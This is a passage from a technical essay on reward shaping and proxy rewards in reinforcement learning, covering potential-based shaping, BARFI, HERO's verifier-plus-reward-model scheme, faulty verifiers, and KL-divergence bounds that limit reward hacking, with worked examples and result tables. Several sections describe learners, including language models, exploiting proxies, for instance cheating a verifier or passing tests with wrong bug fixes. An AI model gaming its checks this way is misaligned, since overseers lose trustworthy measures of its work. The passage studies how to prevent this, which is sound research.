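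Suppose the robot in the maze picks the correct door in the third room and then fails in the fifth. Its discounted bonuses from the third room onwards add up to −0.2, which is also what it gets immediately for picking a wrong door in the third room. A method that uses only whole returns therefore can't distinguish the doors until the robot first leaves the maze, just as if there were no bonus. The robot learned the route far sooner with the flat bonus, despite that bonus's faults.

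Other algorithms, such as Q-learning, can benefit. Q-learning keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that follows each action in each state. It updates this estimate using the next reward plus its estimate for the next state, without waiting for the episode to end. If all Q-values start at zero, the reward for choosing the first correct door immediately raises the Q-value of that choice.

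Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that the help from potential-based shaping amounts to a better starting guess. Given the same experiences, a learner that receives the bonus makes the same updates as one that doesn't but whose initial Q-values are higher by $\Phi(s)$. Both also choose actions with the same probabilities, because $\Phi(s)$ raises the value of every action in a state equally and the usual selection rules depend only on differences between Q-values. A poor potential is therefore a poor starting guess, and Wiewiora warns that when Q-values start too low, the time needed to find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions.

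Even a perfect potential can fail to guide a learner whose Q-values start too high or too low. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, set the potential of each cell in a 25-by-25 grid to the return that the best policy earns from there. Every correct move then earns zero and every other move earns less. A learner whose Q-values started at zero quickly found the route. With initial values of 1 or −1, it had not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. Values that start too high make the learner try every action in each state, and values that start too low can make it stick with whichever action it tried first. Müller and Kudenko correct this by adding a constant to every potential except those of final states. The limits also differ by type of learner. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*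 (2025) cites a proof that some forms of shaping speed up learners that build a model of their environment.

Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments, though the theorem doesn't cover most of them. In CartPole, where the learner balances a pole on a moving cart for a score of up to 500, they gave the learner a bonus whenever its action matched that of a known good policy. Adding this bonus directly gave an average score of 499, while using it as a potential gave 9. When the bonus was for imitating a bad policy, adding it directly gave 9 and using it as a potential gave 500.

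The telescoping sum explains the reversal. These potentials depend on the action as well as the state, so the bonuses that follow an action add up to minus that action's potential. A potential meant to reward good actions therefore penalizes them. The CartPole results are a good reason to avoid such potentials, but they don't contradict the theorem, which covers only potentials that depend on the state alone.

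A more relevant result comes from MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to escape a valley. One bonus rewarded high velocity, which is part of the car's state. If the bonus depended on nothing else, the theorem applies and the best policy was unchanged. The learner still scored 0.00, compared with 0.63 with the direct bonus. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful applications of reinforcement learning in robotics have used direct bonuses, which lack the guarantee.

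### Adjusting the proxy by its results

The method that Gupta and colleagues propose, BARFI, accepts any bonus the designer writes and learns how much of it to use. It trains the policy on a blend of the true reward $R$ and the proxy $\tilde R$:

$$R_w(s,a)=w_1(s,a)+w_2(s)\,R(s,a)+w_3(s)\,\tilde R(s,a)$$

An inner loop trains a policy on $R_w$. An outer loop then measures the policy's true return and adjusts the weights $w$ to raise it. The outer loop can lower $w_3$ to zero or below in states where the proxy is misleading.

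To do this, the outer loop has to know how a small change in $w$ would alter the finished policy. Retraining for every possible change would take far too long. BARFI instead uses the fact that when inner training has converged, the average update $u$ to the policy's parameters $x$ is zero. If $w$ changes slightly, $x$ must move just enough to keep $u$ at zero, so

$$\frac{dx}{dw}=-\Big(\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial u}{\partial w}$$

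Multiplying this by $dJ/dx$, the effect of the parameters on the true return, gives the direction in which to adjust $w$. BARFI approximates the inverse with a series, so the computation grows linearly with the number of parameters.

The outer loop may also meet its objective by ignoring the proxy altogether, but then the inner learner has only a sparse reward to learn from. BARFI therefore penalises a high discount factor in the inner loop. With a low discount factor, the inner learner gives little weight to later rewards, so it can do well only if $R_w$ rewards good actions soon after they happen.

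BARFI did well with both good and bad bonuses, scoring 487 and 476 respectively in CartPole, and 0.99 and 0.90 in MountainCar. In a grid with a reward of 100 at the goal and a bonus of 50 for entering the centre cell, a learner trained on the sum of the two can collect reward by repeatedly entering and leaving the centre, but BARFI learned to penalise entering it.

These results lack the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides. The derivation assumes that inner training has converged, which practical runs only approximate. The outer loop also needs some episodes to earn true reward, since $dJ/dx$ is zero if none do. BARFI first collects episodes with the plain sum, but that helps only if the proxy sometimes leads the learner to the goal. If each measurement of the true reward needs an expert, the outer loop would take a lot of expert time.

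### Ranking answers within a group

For a language model's half-finished solution to a maths problem, a natural potential is the probability that it will end in the right answer. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, estimated this probability at five points in each solution by having the model complete the solution several times from each point. They credited each segment with the change it made to the estimate. After equal numbers of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained only on final answers. But the extra completions made up 91% of the text generated in training. With equal amounts of generated text, the model trained on the dense reward was 14.3 points behind, and with equal training time it was 7.8 points behind.

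HERO, by Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, gets its dense signal more cheaply by scoring each finished answer once. It combines two graders. The *verifier* is a program that compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. The *reward model* is a neural network, trained on pairs of better and worse answers, that gives any answer a score. Training on one problem goes as follows:

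1. The language model writes several answers, eight in the main experiments.
2. The verifier sorts them into an accepted group and a rejected group.
3. The reward model scores every answer.
4. HERO rescales the scores within each group, so that the lowest becomes $z=0$ and the highest $z=1$.
5. It converts $z$ into a reward, using a separate range for each group.

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\delta_0+2\delta_0 z & \text{if the verifier rejects the answer}\\ 1-\delta_1+2\delta_1 z & \text{if the verifier accepts it}\end{cases}$$

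The two ranges stay apart only if $\delta_0+\delta_1<1$. Tao and colleagues set both $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$ to 0.05 for problems whose answers are easy to check and to 0.1 otherwise. Suppose the reward model gives two rejected answers scores of 2 and 8, and two accepted answers scores of 3 and 5. If $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$ are both 0.1, the rejected answers earn rewards of −0.1 and 0.1, and the accepted ones earn 0.9 and 1.1. The rejected answer that scored 8 still earns 0.8 less than the accepted answer that scored 3.

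This also limits how much accuracy a policy could lose by raising its reward-model score. Each reward is within 0.1 of the verifier's 0 or 1, so a policy's average reward is within 0.1 of its accuracy as the verifier measures it. The policy with the highest average reward can therefore be at most 20 percentage points less accurate than the most accurate policy, or 10 points with widths of 0.05. Potential-based shaping would allow no such loss.

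The limit is weaker during training. HERO uses GRPO, a common algorithm that reinforces answers whose rewards are above the average for the same problem. In its usual form, GRPO also divides each answer's distance from that average by the standard deviation of the rewards. If the verifier rejects every answer, the rewards run only from −0.1 to 0.1, but the division stretches them to the same scale as the difference between right and wrong answers. The reward model's scores then determine which wrong answers are reinforced, at full strength. These are also the problems where HERO could help most, since the verifier alone would give no update.

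HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. This weight multiplies all the rewards for a problem equally, so the same division would cancel it unless the program applies the weight afterwards. *VeriGate* (2026) proposes a related design that uses dense scores for the steps of a solution only when the verifier is uninformative.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on three sets of 2,000 maths problems. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four tests that a program can mark and two that it can't mark reliably.

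| Training problems | Test answers | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Half of each | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

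The grouping seems to account for much of the gain. When Tao and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of the two graders' outputs, the best weighting reached 58.7 on the easy-to-check tests, hardly more than the verifier alone. Training on the reward model alone could make accuracy collapse. On hard-to-check problems, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps, while accuracy on a standard maths test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20%, and was close to zero by step 150.

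The scores on hard-to-check tests are less certain, because another language model marked the answers and one of the two tests has only 250 problems. On a second, weaker model trained on easy-to-check problems, HERO's lead over the better of the two single graders was smaller, at 2.0 points on the easy-to-check tests and 2.3 on the hard-to-check tests.

### When the verifier is wrong

HERO prevents the proxy reward from overruling the verifier, but the verifier is sometimes wrong. Tao and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on 750 answers to problems that are hard to mark. The best accepted no wrong answers but recognised only 68% of the right ones. The other two recognised 39% and 10%, often missing a correct answer because its format was unexpected.

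A correct answer that the verifier rejects can receive a reward of at most 0.1. If at least two of the eight answers passed, training makes the rejected one less likely, however highly the reward model scored it. The reward model helps mainly when the verifier rejects every answer, by ranking the correct one above the others. This may be why HERO did so much better than the verifier alone after training on hard-to-check problems (56.8 against 47.4 on the easy-to-check tests). However, Tao and colleagues chose those problems because a generated solution had failed the check, so some were probably too difficult for the model that attempted them.

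Wrong answers that pass the verifier are more dangerous than correct answers that fail. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty verifiers and finds that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that the model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one experiment, researchers made a verifier for arithmetic problems accept wrong answers that contained the word "python", and the share of correct answers ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate verifier.

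HERO would offer little protection when the checker accepts a wrong answer, because every accepted answer earns at least 0.9 and the reward model can change that by at most 0.2. Rule-based checkers for maths rarely accept wrong answers, but software tests do so more often. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of tasks sampled from a standard benchmark, in which an automated attacker found an incorrect bug fix that passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks.

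Multiplying the true reward by the dense proxy would let a low proxy score cancel the true reward. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) multiplies the verifier's output by a score from a discriminator, a network trained to tell the model's outputs from human demonstrations. In a programming task where cheating the verifier was easy to learn but also easy for the discriminator to detect, the product fell to zero for solutions flagged as cheating, whereas a sum still rewarded them. In a bug-fixing task, the choice between product and sum made little difference. Multiplying can also cancel the true reward for an unusual but correct solution if the discriminator misclassifies it as cheating.

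## What closeness between two policies guarantees

HERO limits the proxy by squeezing its score into a narrow range around the verifier's 0 or 1. With two learners, a designer can instead leave the proxy reward unchanged and require the policy trained on it to behave much like the true-reward policy. Policies that behave alike earn similar true returns, but how alike they must be depends on what the designer compares and how long an episode lasts. The policy trained on the proxy can also only be about as good as the true-reward policy.

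### From visits to returns

Proofs about closeness mostly use the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the most that their probabilities for the same event can differ. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. If one robot takes the correct door with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5, and both choose evenly among the wrong doors, the distance is 0.1.

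A policy's return is the average reward under its occupancy measure, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. The returns of two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ therefore differ by

$$J(\pi,R)-J(\pi',R)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\pi'}(s,a)\big)R(s,a)$$

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The difference is largest if all the state-action pairs that $\pi$ visits more often pay $R_{\max}$ and all the others pay nothing. The extra visits add up to the total variation distance, so

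$$|J(\pi,R)-J(\pi',R)|\le\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mu_\pi,\mu_{\pi'})$$

*A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the bound in this form. If rewards can also be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the right side doubles. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the highest possible return is 100, and two policies whose visits differ by 0.05 have returns within 5 of each other. The bound holds for any reward in that range, so the designer can apply it without knowing the true reward.

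### From actions to visits

Visits are hard to measure in a large task, whereas a program can read the action probabilities directly from both policies. Suppose these differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation in every state. Imagine two robots, one for each policy, that start in the same place and share their luck as far as possible, so they choose the same action wherever their probabilities overlap, and the same action has the same result for both. At each step they part with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Counting steps from 0, they have parted by step $t$ with probability at most $(t+1)\varepsilon$. Weighting each step by its discount gives

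$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\mu_\pi,\mu_{\pi'})\le(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t(t+1)\,\varepsilon=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, prove that the same bound holds if $\varepsilon$ is only the average difference over the states that one of the policies visits. Combining it with the bound on returns gives

$$|J(\pi,R)-J(\pi',R)|\le\frac{R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

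With a discount factor of 0.99, an average action difference of 0.01 limits the distance between visits to 1, which allows completely different visits. This can happen when a corridor forks at the first step, one policy always turns left, the other always turns right, and they act identically in every other state. The first step has a weight of $1-\gamma=0.01$ in the average, so the average action difference is 0.01, but the two policies never visit the same state after the fork. If the left branch gives a reward of 1 per step and the right branch gives none, the policies' returns are 99 and 0.

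Xu and colleagues use a similar fork to show how the loss grows with the horizon. One branch pays 1 per step for ever and the other −1. An expert takes the good branch with probability 0.9 and an imitator with probability 0.85. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average action difference is 0.0005 and the returns differ by 9.9, just under the limit of 10. If the designer measures KL divergence instead, the guarantee is weaker. *Pinsker's inequality*, which converts one measure into the other, is

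$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)/2}$$

In this example it raises the limit from 10 to about 148.

Small differences in actions can therefore cause a large loss of reward, and some large differences are harmless. *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) illustrates both with a two-state example. The agent starts in a state that gives no reward, and one action moves it to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. Suppose a reference policy takes this action with probability 0.1 at each step, and the discount factor is 0.99.

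| Policy | Probability of moving on | Action difference from the reference in the starting state | Distance in visits | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves on | 0 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Reference | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 90.8 |
| Moves on at once | 1 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 99.0 |

A limit of 0.5 on the action difference would admit the worst policy and exclude the best one, while the same limit on the distance in visits would do the opposite. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some environments, a tiny KL divergence between action probabilities can eliminate nearly all the return, while reaching the best policy requires an arbitrarily large divergence. They give the example of a car on a cliff road, where a slightly higher chance of one sharp turn barely changes the driver's behaviour but greatly changes where the car ends up.

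### When the reward comes only once

For a sparse reward, the formula with $(1-\gamma)^2$ gives a looser bound than necessary, because it allows for a reward at every step. If an episode has $T$ steps and gives a single reward of 1 for success, the expected undiscounted return is the probability of success. The two robots diverge during the episode with probability at most $T\varepsilon$, and otherwise have the same outcome, so their success probabilities differ by at most $T\varepsilon$. Over 100 steps, a per-step difference of 0.001 lowers the success probability by at most 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, the general formula bounds the loss only at 10, ten times the maximum return.

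For a language model, each step is a token (a word or part of a word), and an answer may have thousands of tokens. With 4,096 tokens, a per-token difference of 0.001 gives a limit of 4.1, which is useless because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. Keeping the loss below 0.1 would require a per-token difference of about 0.000024. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the length of the answer plays the role that $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays in tasks with discounting.

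*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) addresses the same difficulty in a related problem, estimating a model's performance from the answers of a slightly different copy. For answers of 4,096 tokens, with a KL divergence between the copies of at most 0.0001 at each token, the classical bound on the estimate's error is 1,677. The paper's sharper analysis lowers the bound to 8.2, or to 4.1 with more detailed measurements, but both are still larger than the maximum reward of 1.

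Comparing complete answers gives a far better guarantee. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over complete answers is the sum of the average divergences at each token. If each of 4,096 tokens contributes 0.0001, the total is 0.41, and by Pinsker's inequality the two models' success probabilities differ by at most 0.45. If the total is 0.01, as in one case that Li and colleagues consider, they differ by at most 0.07. Laidlaw and colleagues show that, in the usual training of language models from human feedback, limiting the divergence between action probabilities is equivalent to limiting the divergence between visits.

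Differences early in an answer also matter more than later ones, since they affect all the text that follows. For this reason, *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes limits that depend on a token's position.

### The argument for staying close

The case for constraining a proxy learner with a true-reward policy has three premises:

1. The true-reward policy earns a high true return.
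2. The proxy learner stays close to the true-reward policy.
3. Policies that are close earn similar true returns.

The proxy learner's true return is therefore nearly as high as the true-reward policy's. For example, if the true-reward policy succeeds in 80% of episodes and the permitted distance lets the two success rates differ by at most 10 percentage points, the proxy learner succeeds in at least 70%.

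Close policies provably earn similar returns, provided the designer accounts for episode length when setting the limit on how far apart they can be. This guarantee limits gains as well as losses, so in the same example the proxy learner can succeed in at most 90% of episodes. Closeness alone gives no reason to expect any improvement on the true-reward policy, so any improvement has to come from the proxy.

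Closeness to the true-reward policy guarantees little if that policy hasn't learned much yet. If it succeeds in 5% of episodes and the other policy's success rate may differ by 10 percentage points, the guaranteed lower bound is below zero, which any policy satisfies.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study language models trained on a pass-or-fail verifier that accepts some wrong answers. They show that the probability of producing a wrong answer that the verifier accepts can exceed the reference policy's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence from the reference. This guarantees rare exploitation of the proxy only if $K$ is small and the reference itself rarely exploits it. As they note, a penalty on divergence limits the size of a change but not its direction, so it could equally well stop the policy from producing more correct answers.

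They also prove that no correction based only on the verifier's output can guarantee fewer accepted errors without reducing the number of correct answers. The verifier gives the same output whichever of the accepted answers are wrong, so a correction that helps in one case does harm in another. The theorem applies to a KL penalty if the reference policy would be the same whichever accepted answers were wrong. It doesn't apply if the reference is a true-reward policy that has learned from the true reward, because that policy would be different if different answers had been correct. Until the true-reward policy has earned some reward, however, the theorem still applies, since the policy contains no information about which answers are correct.

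The remaining premise, that the proxy learner stays close, may not hold. Many algorithms penalize distance rather than strictly limiting it, and a large enough gain in proxy reward can outweigh the penalty.

### Three actions and a misleading proxy

An agent makes a single choice among three actions. Honest work has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0.6. An exploit has a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1. Idling earns nothing from either. The proxy learner chooses a policy $\pi$ that maximises the proxy reward minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the true-reward policy, written $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

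$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\tilde R(a)-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$$

The probabilities must add up to 1, which a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero gives

$$\tilde R(a)-\beta\Big(\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$, and choosing $\lambda$ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the result that *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in the same way:

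$$\pi(a)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{\tilde R(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)\,e^{\tilde R(b)/\beta}}$$

The learner thus multiplies each of the reference's probabilities by a factor that grows with the proxy reward. A small $\beta$ makes these factors very unequal.

Suppose the true-reward policy has learned its task fairly well and chooses honest work, the exploit and idling with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With $\beta=1$, the three products are $0.8e^{0.6}=1.458$, $0.1e=0.272$ and 0.1. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.797, 0.149 and 0.055, so the true return is about 0.80. With $\beta=0.1$, the products are 322.7, 2,202.6 and 0.1, so the exploit's probability rises to 0.87 and the true return falls to 0.13. The next table compares this reference policy with an untrained one that gives each action a probability of one third.

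| Penalty weight $\beta$ | True return with the competent reference | True return with the untrained reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

With the untrained reference, a proxy learner with $\beta=1$ does no better than chance. Changing $\beta$ hardly helps, since the highest true return is 0.34, at $\beta \approx 2.5$.

*GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, explains this with the ratio of two options' probabilities. In the present example,

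$$\frac{\pi(\text{honest})}{\pi(\text{exploit})}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{honest})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{exploit})}\;e^{(0.6-1)/\beta}$$

If the reference gives both options the same probability, only the proxy determines which one the trained policy favors. The constraint keeps honest work more likely than the exploit only if $\beta$ exceeds 0.4 divided by the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities under the reference. That threshold is 0.19 for the competent reference, whose ratio is 8, and 0.58 for a reference that chooses honest work only twice as often as the exploit. It grows without limit as the ratio approaches 1.

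A proxy that rates the exploit no higher than honest work is much less dangerous. For example, a faulty pass-or-fail verifier gives 1 to both a correct answer and a successful cheat. The exponential factor is therefore 1, and the best policy keeps the reference's ratio of cheats to correct answers at every $\beta$. Suppose the reference answers correctly 40% of the time, cheats successfully 10% of the time and fails otherwise. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy answers correctly 80% of the time and cheats 20% of the time. The cheating rate doubles, but so does the true return. However, training might not reach this policy. Moya and colleagues show that training on the verifier's reward alone can increase the share of cheats among accepted answers over time.

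### Which policy comes first in the divergence

The penalty above puts the learner first, as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This divergence is infinite if the learner ever does something the reference never does. The opposite order, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, is infinite if the learner never does something the reference sometimes does, but it can stay finite when the learner takes actions the reference never takes.

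The difference is large when the reference never exploits. Suppose it chooses honest work with probability 0.9 and idling with probability 0.1, and $\beta=0.1$. With the learner first, the exploit remains impossible and the proxy moves nearly all of idling's probability to honest work, which raises the true return from 0.9 to above 0.999. With the reference first, the best policy chooses the exploit with probability 0.765 and honest work with probability 0.225. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves more generally that, with the reference first, a small penalty leaves nearly all the probability on whichever option has the highest reward.

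Putting the learner first is therefore safer, but it fully prevents the exploit only if the reference gives the exploit exactly zero probability, which neural-network policies seldom do. If the reference chooses the exploit with probability 0.001 and honest work with probability 0.899, the learner's true return is 0.94 with $\beta=0.1$ but only 0.23 with $\beta=0.05$.

The safer order also forbids good actions that the reference never takes. Nazari, Jahani and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Forget Your Teacher*, put the reference first in their experiments so that their student policy could try actions outside its teacher's behaviour. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows that even a fairly good reference can cause problems if its actions vary too little. The experiment fixed a reference policy's average action at a level worth 60%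 of the best performance and varied only the spread of its actions around that average. As the spread shrank towards zero, the penalty and its gradients became enormous, training became unstable and returns fell.

Another problem arises when the reference only imitates the policy the designer trusts. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) show that the learner and the trusted policy can both be very close to the imitation while the learner's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite. Suppose a careful driver never swerves off a cliff road, an imitation trained on limited data swerves with probability 0.005, and the learner does the same. The learner's divergence from the imitation is 0 and the driver's is about 0.005, but the learner's divergence from the driver is infinite. This matters less if all rewards are bounded, because total variation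 distance obeys the triangle inequality and the learner is only 0.005 from the driver at each such decision. But if no number of safe trips can make up for a crash, a 0.005 chance of swerving may be too high.

Unfamiliar situations weaken the constraint further. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that averages over many hypotheses about the person it imitates. One hypothesis is that the person will behave as before until some event first happens, then pursue the reward by any means. No data from before the event can count against it. If this hypothesis has a weight of one in a thousand, a learner that follows it accumulates a total divergence of at most $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9, however long it runs. Only a tighter limit on total divergence can exclude the behaviour. Their theorem concerns an idealised imitator, but they also fine-tuned a language model and found that it exploited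 the same weakness, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. A true-reward policy has a similar weakness, because its behaviour in states it has never reached reflects nothing about the true reward.

### When each learner follows the other

So far, only the proxy learner has moved towards the true-reward policy. A designer might also pull the true-reward policy towards the proxy learner, hoping that it will pick up useful behaviour. Each policy then serves as a reference for the other, and neither is fixed.

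Suppose that, with the same three actions, honest work pays off only at the end of a long task that neither learner can complete yet, so the true-reward policy has received only zero reward. Both learners start with a probability of one third for each action, and $\beta=1$ for both. They take turns, each finding its best policy given the other's current one. With no reward to distinguish the actions, the true-reward learner does best by copying the proxy learner's policy exactly. The proxy learner then multiplies the copied probabilities by $e^{\tilde R(a)}$, and the true-reward learner copies the result.

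Both policies choose the exploit with probability 0.49 after one round, 0.88 after five, and 0.98 after ten. By then the probability of honest work has fallen to 0.018, the same as if the proxy learner had trained once with an untrained reference and $\beta=0.1$. The discrepancy between the two policies is zero each time the true-reward policy copies the proxy learner, so a designer who watches only the discrepancy would think the constraint is working perfectly.

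The damage is also hard to undo. As both learners choose honest work less often, the true-reward policy has fewer chances to learn that honest work is rewarded. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar problem in language models, where training gradually eliminates all but one way of solving a problem. As a solution appears in fewer of the model's attempts, its expected contribution to the updates shrinks towards zero.

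If the true-reward policy already knows the true rewards, the outcome changes. In each round it multiplies the probability of honest work by $e^1$ before the proxy learner responds, so over a full round the two learners together multiply each action's probability by $e^{R(a)+\tilde R(a)}$. This is equivalent to training on the sum of the two rewards. Honest work totals 1.6 and the exploit totals 1, so honest work wins. With separate penalty weights, $\beta_R$ for the true-reward policy and $\beta_{\tilde R}$ for the proxy learner, the deciding sum is

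$$\frac{R(a)}{\beta_R}+\frac{\tilde R(a)}{\beta_{\tilde R}}$$

Honest work wins if $\beta_{\tilde R}$ is more than 0.4 times $\beta_R$. The designer should therefore pull the proxy learner strongly towards the true-reward policy, and pull the true-reward policy towards the proxy learner weakly or not at all.

These calculations assume that each learner finds its exact optimum in every round. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) studies a case with the same arithmetic, in which a developer periodically replaces a language model's reference with the current model. In theory, $k$ rounds with weight $\beta$ have the same optimum as one round with weight $\beta/k$. But the replacements improved the model's summaries in practice, and Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to training that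 settled where the proxy was more accurate. A moving reference therefore isn't always harmful, but it no longer anchors the learner to the true reward.

### The price of a tight limit

Limiting how far the proxy learner can be from a reference policy protects the true reward if the reference is competent and rarely exploits the proxy, the learner moves towards the reference rather than the reference towards the learner, and the limit is tight enough to outweigh whatever exploiting the proxy would gain. A tighter limit also leaves the learner less room to improve.

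The analysis by Moya and colleagues lets us quantify this. Suppose training starts at the reference, where a share $p_0$ of answers passes the verifier. If every update raises the pass rate minus $\beta K$, then $K$ is at most $(1-p_0)/\beta$, because the pass rate can't exceed 1. With $p_0=0.5$, a designer needs a $\beta$ of 25 to guarantee in advance that exploits become at most 10 percentage points more common. At that setting, if half of the reference's answers to each prompt pass, the best policy passes 51% of the time. With $\beta=1$ it would pass 73% of the time, but the advance guarantee would only limit the increase in exploits to 50 points. A designer who measures $K$ during training can use the measured value instead, which is often much smaller than this limit.

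Experiments with language models also suggest that the KL penalty has drawbacks. Ackermann and colleagues compared it with a method that doesn't limit distance from a reference but favours policies whose proxy reward barely changes when the model's parameters change slightly. Their method did better than a KL penalty across a range of tasks, and on maths problems marked by another language model, it stopped the learner from exploiting the marker's mistakes. Because the method itself counters reward hacking, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the KL penalty's drawbacks. They also report that KL penalties slow training, and that some developers have stopped using them where simple rules determine the reward.

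The penalty can lower the true return when the learner is already better than its reference. Moya and colleagues give an example with two answers that the verifier accepts, one right and one wrong. The learner already gives the right answer a higher probability, relative to the wrong one, than the reference does. A penalty that restores the reference's ratio then makes the wrong answer more likely, and the verifier's reward doesn't counteract this because both answers score the same.

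When the reference policy is weak, no penalty for departing from it works well. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a heavy penalty holds the learner to the reference's poor performance, while a light one lets it exploit the proxy. Nazari and colleagues similarly warn that a teacher acting at random in most states makes its student act at random too.

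Sparse rewards make this problem hard to avoid, because when the true reward is so rare that a proxy is essential, a policy trained on the true reward learns almost nothing. Staying close to that policy then does almost nothing to protect performance on the true reward. When the true reward comes often enough to train a good policy, the designer has little need of a proxy. The constraint is most useful between these cases, when the true-reward policy is competent in part of the task.

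In the maze, for example, a true-reward policy might have learned the first seven doors from the few episodes that reached the exit, while still guessing at the last three. It leaves the maze in only one episode out of 64, so a floor based on its return is useless. But it is a good reference in the first seven rooms, where a tight limit keeps the proxy learner from walking back and forth to collect bonuses. In the last three rooms it favours no door, so the proxy reward determines which doors the learner chooses. If the proxy rewards the correct doors, the proxy learner starts reaching the exit, and the true-reward policy can learn from its episodes and become a better reference. But if the proxy rewards going in and out of the ninth room, the limit does little to prevent the learner from doing so.

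## Keeping the two learners' behaviour close

The loosest way to link two learners is to train both on the same episodes without otherwise constraining their policies. Tighter methods penalise differences between the policies, so the designer has to decide which learner should follow the other and for how long.

### Learning from another policy's episodes

Action guidance, the method of Huang and Ontañón, links the learners by letting the proxy-reward policy choose most of the actions at first, then handing control to the true-reward policy. In the short-handover version, the proxy-reward policy chooses 95% of the actions for 800,000 steps, and its share then falls to zero over another million. In the long-handover version, these periods last 2 million and 7 million steps. The true-reward policy, which the designer deploys, comes to act like the proxy-reward policy only where doing so has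 earned true reward.

Huang and Ontañón tested this on three tasks in their strategy game. The table gives the average true reward per episode over ten runs. "Skipping" means a policy was not trained on any batch of experience that contained none of its own reward.

| Training | Attack the enemy | Produce combat units | Win the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Proxy reward only | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
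| Short handover | 11.00 | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Short handover, skipping | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |
| Long handover | 11.00 | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Long handover, skipping | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |
| Proxy-reward policy keeps half the actions | 11.00 | 9.67 | 0.40 |

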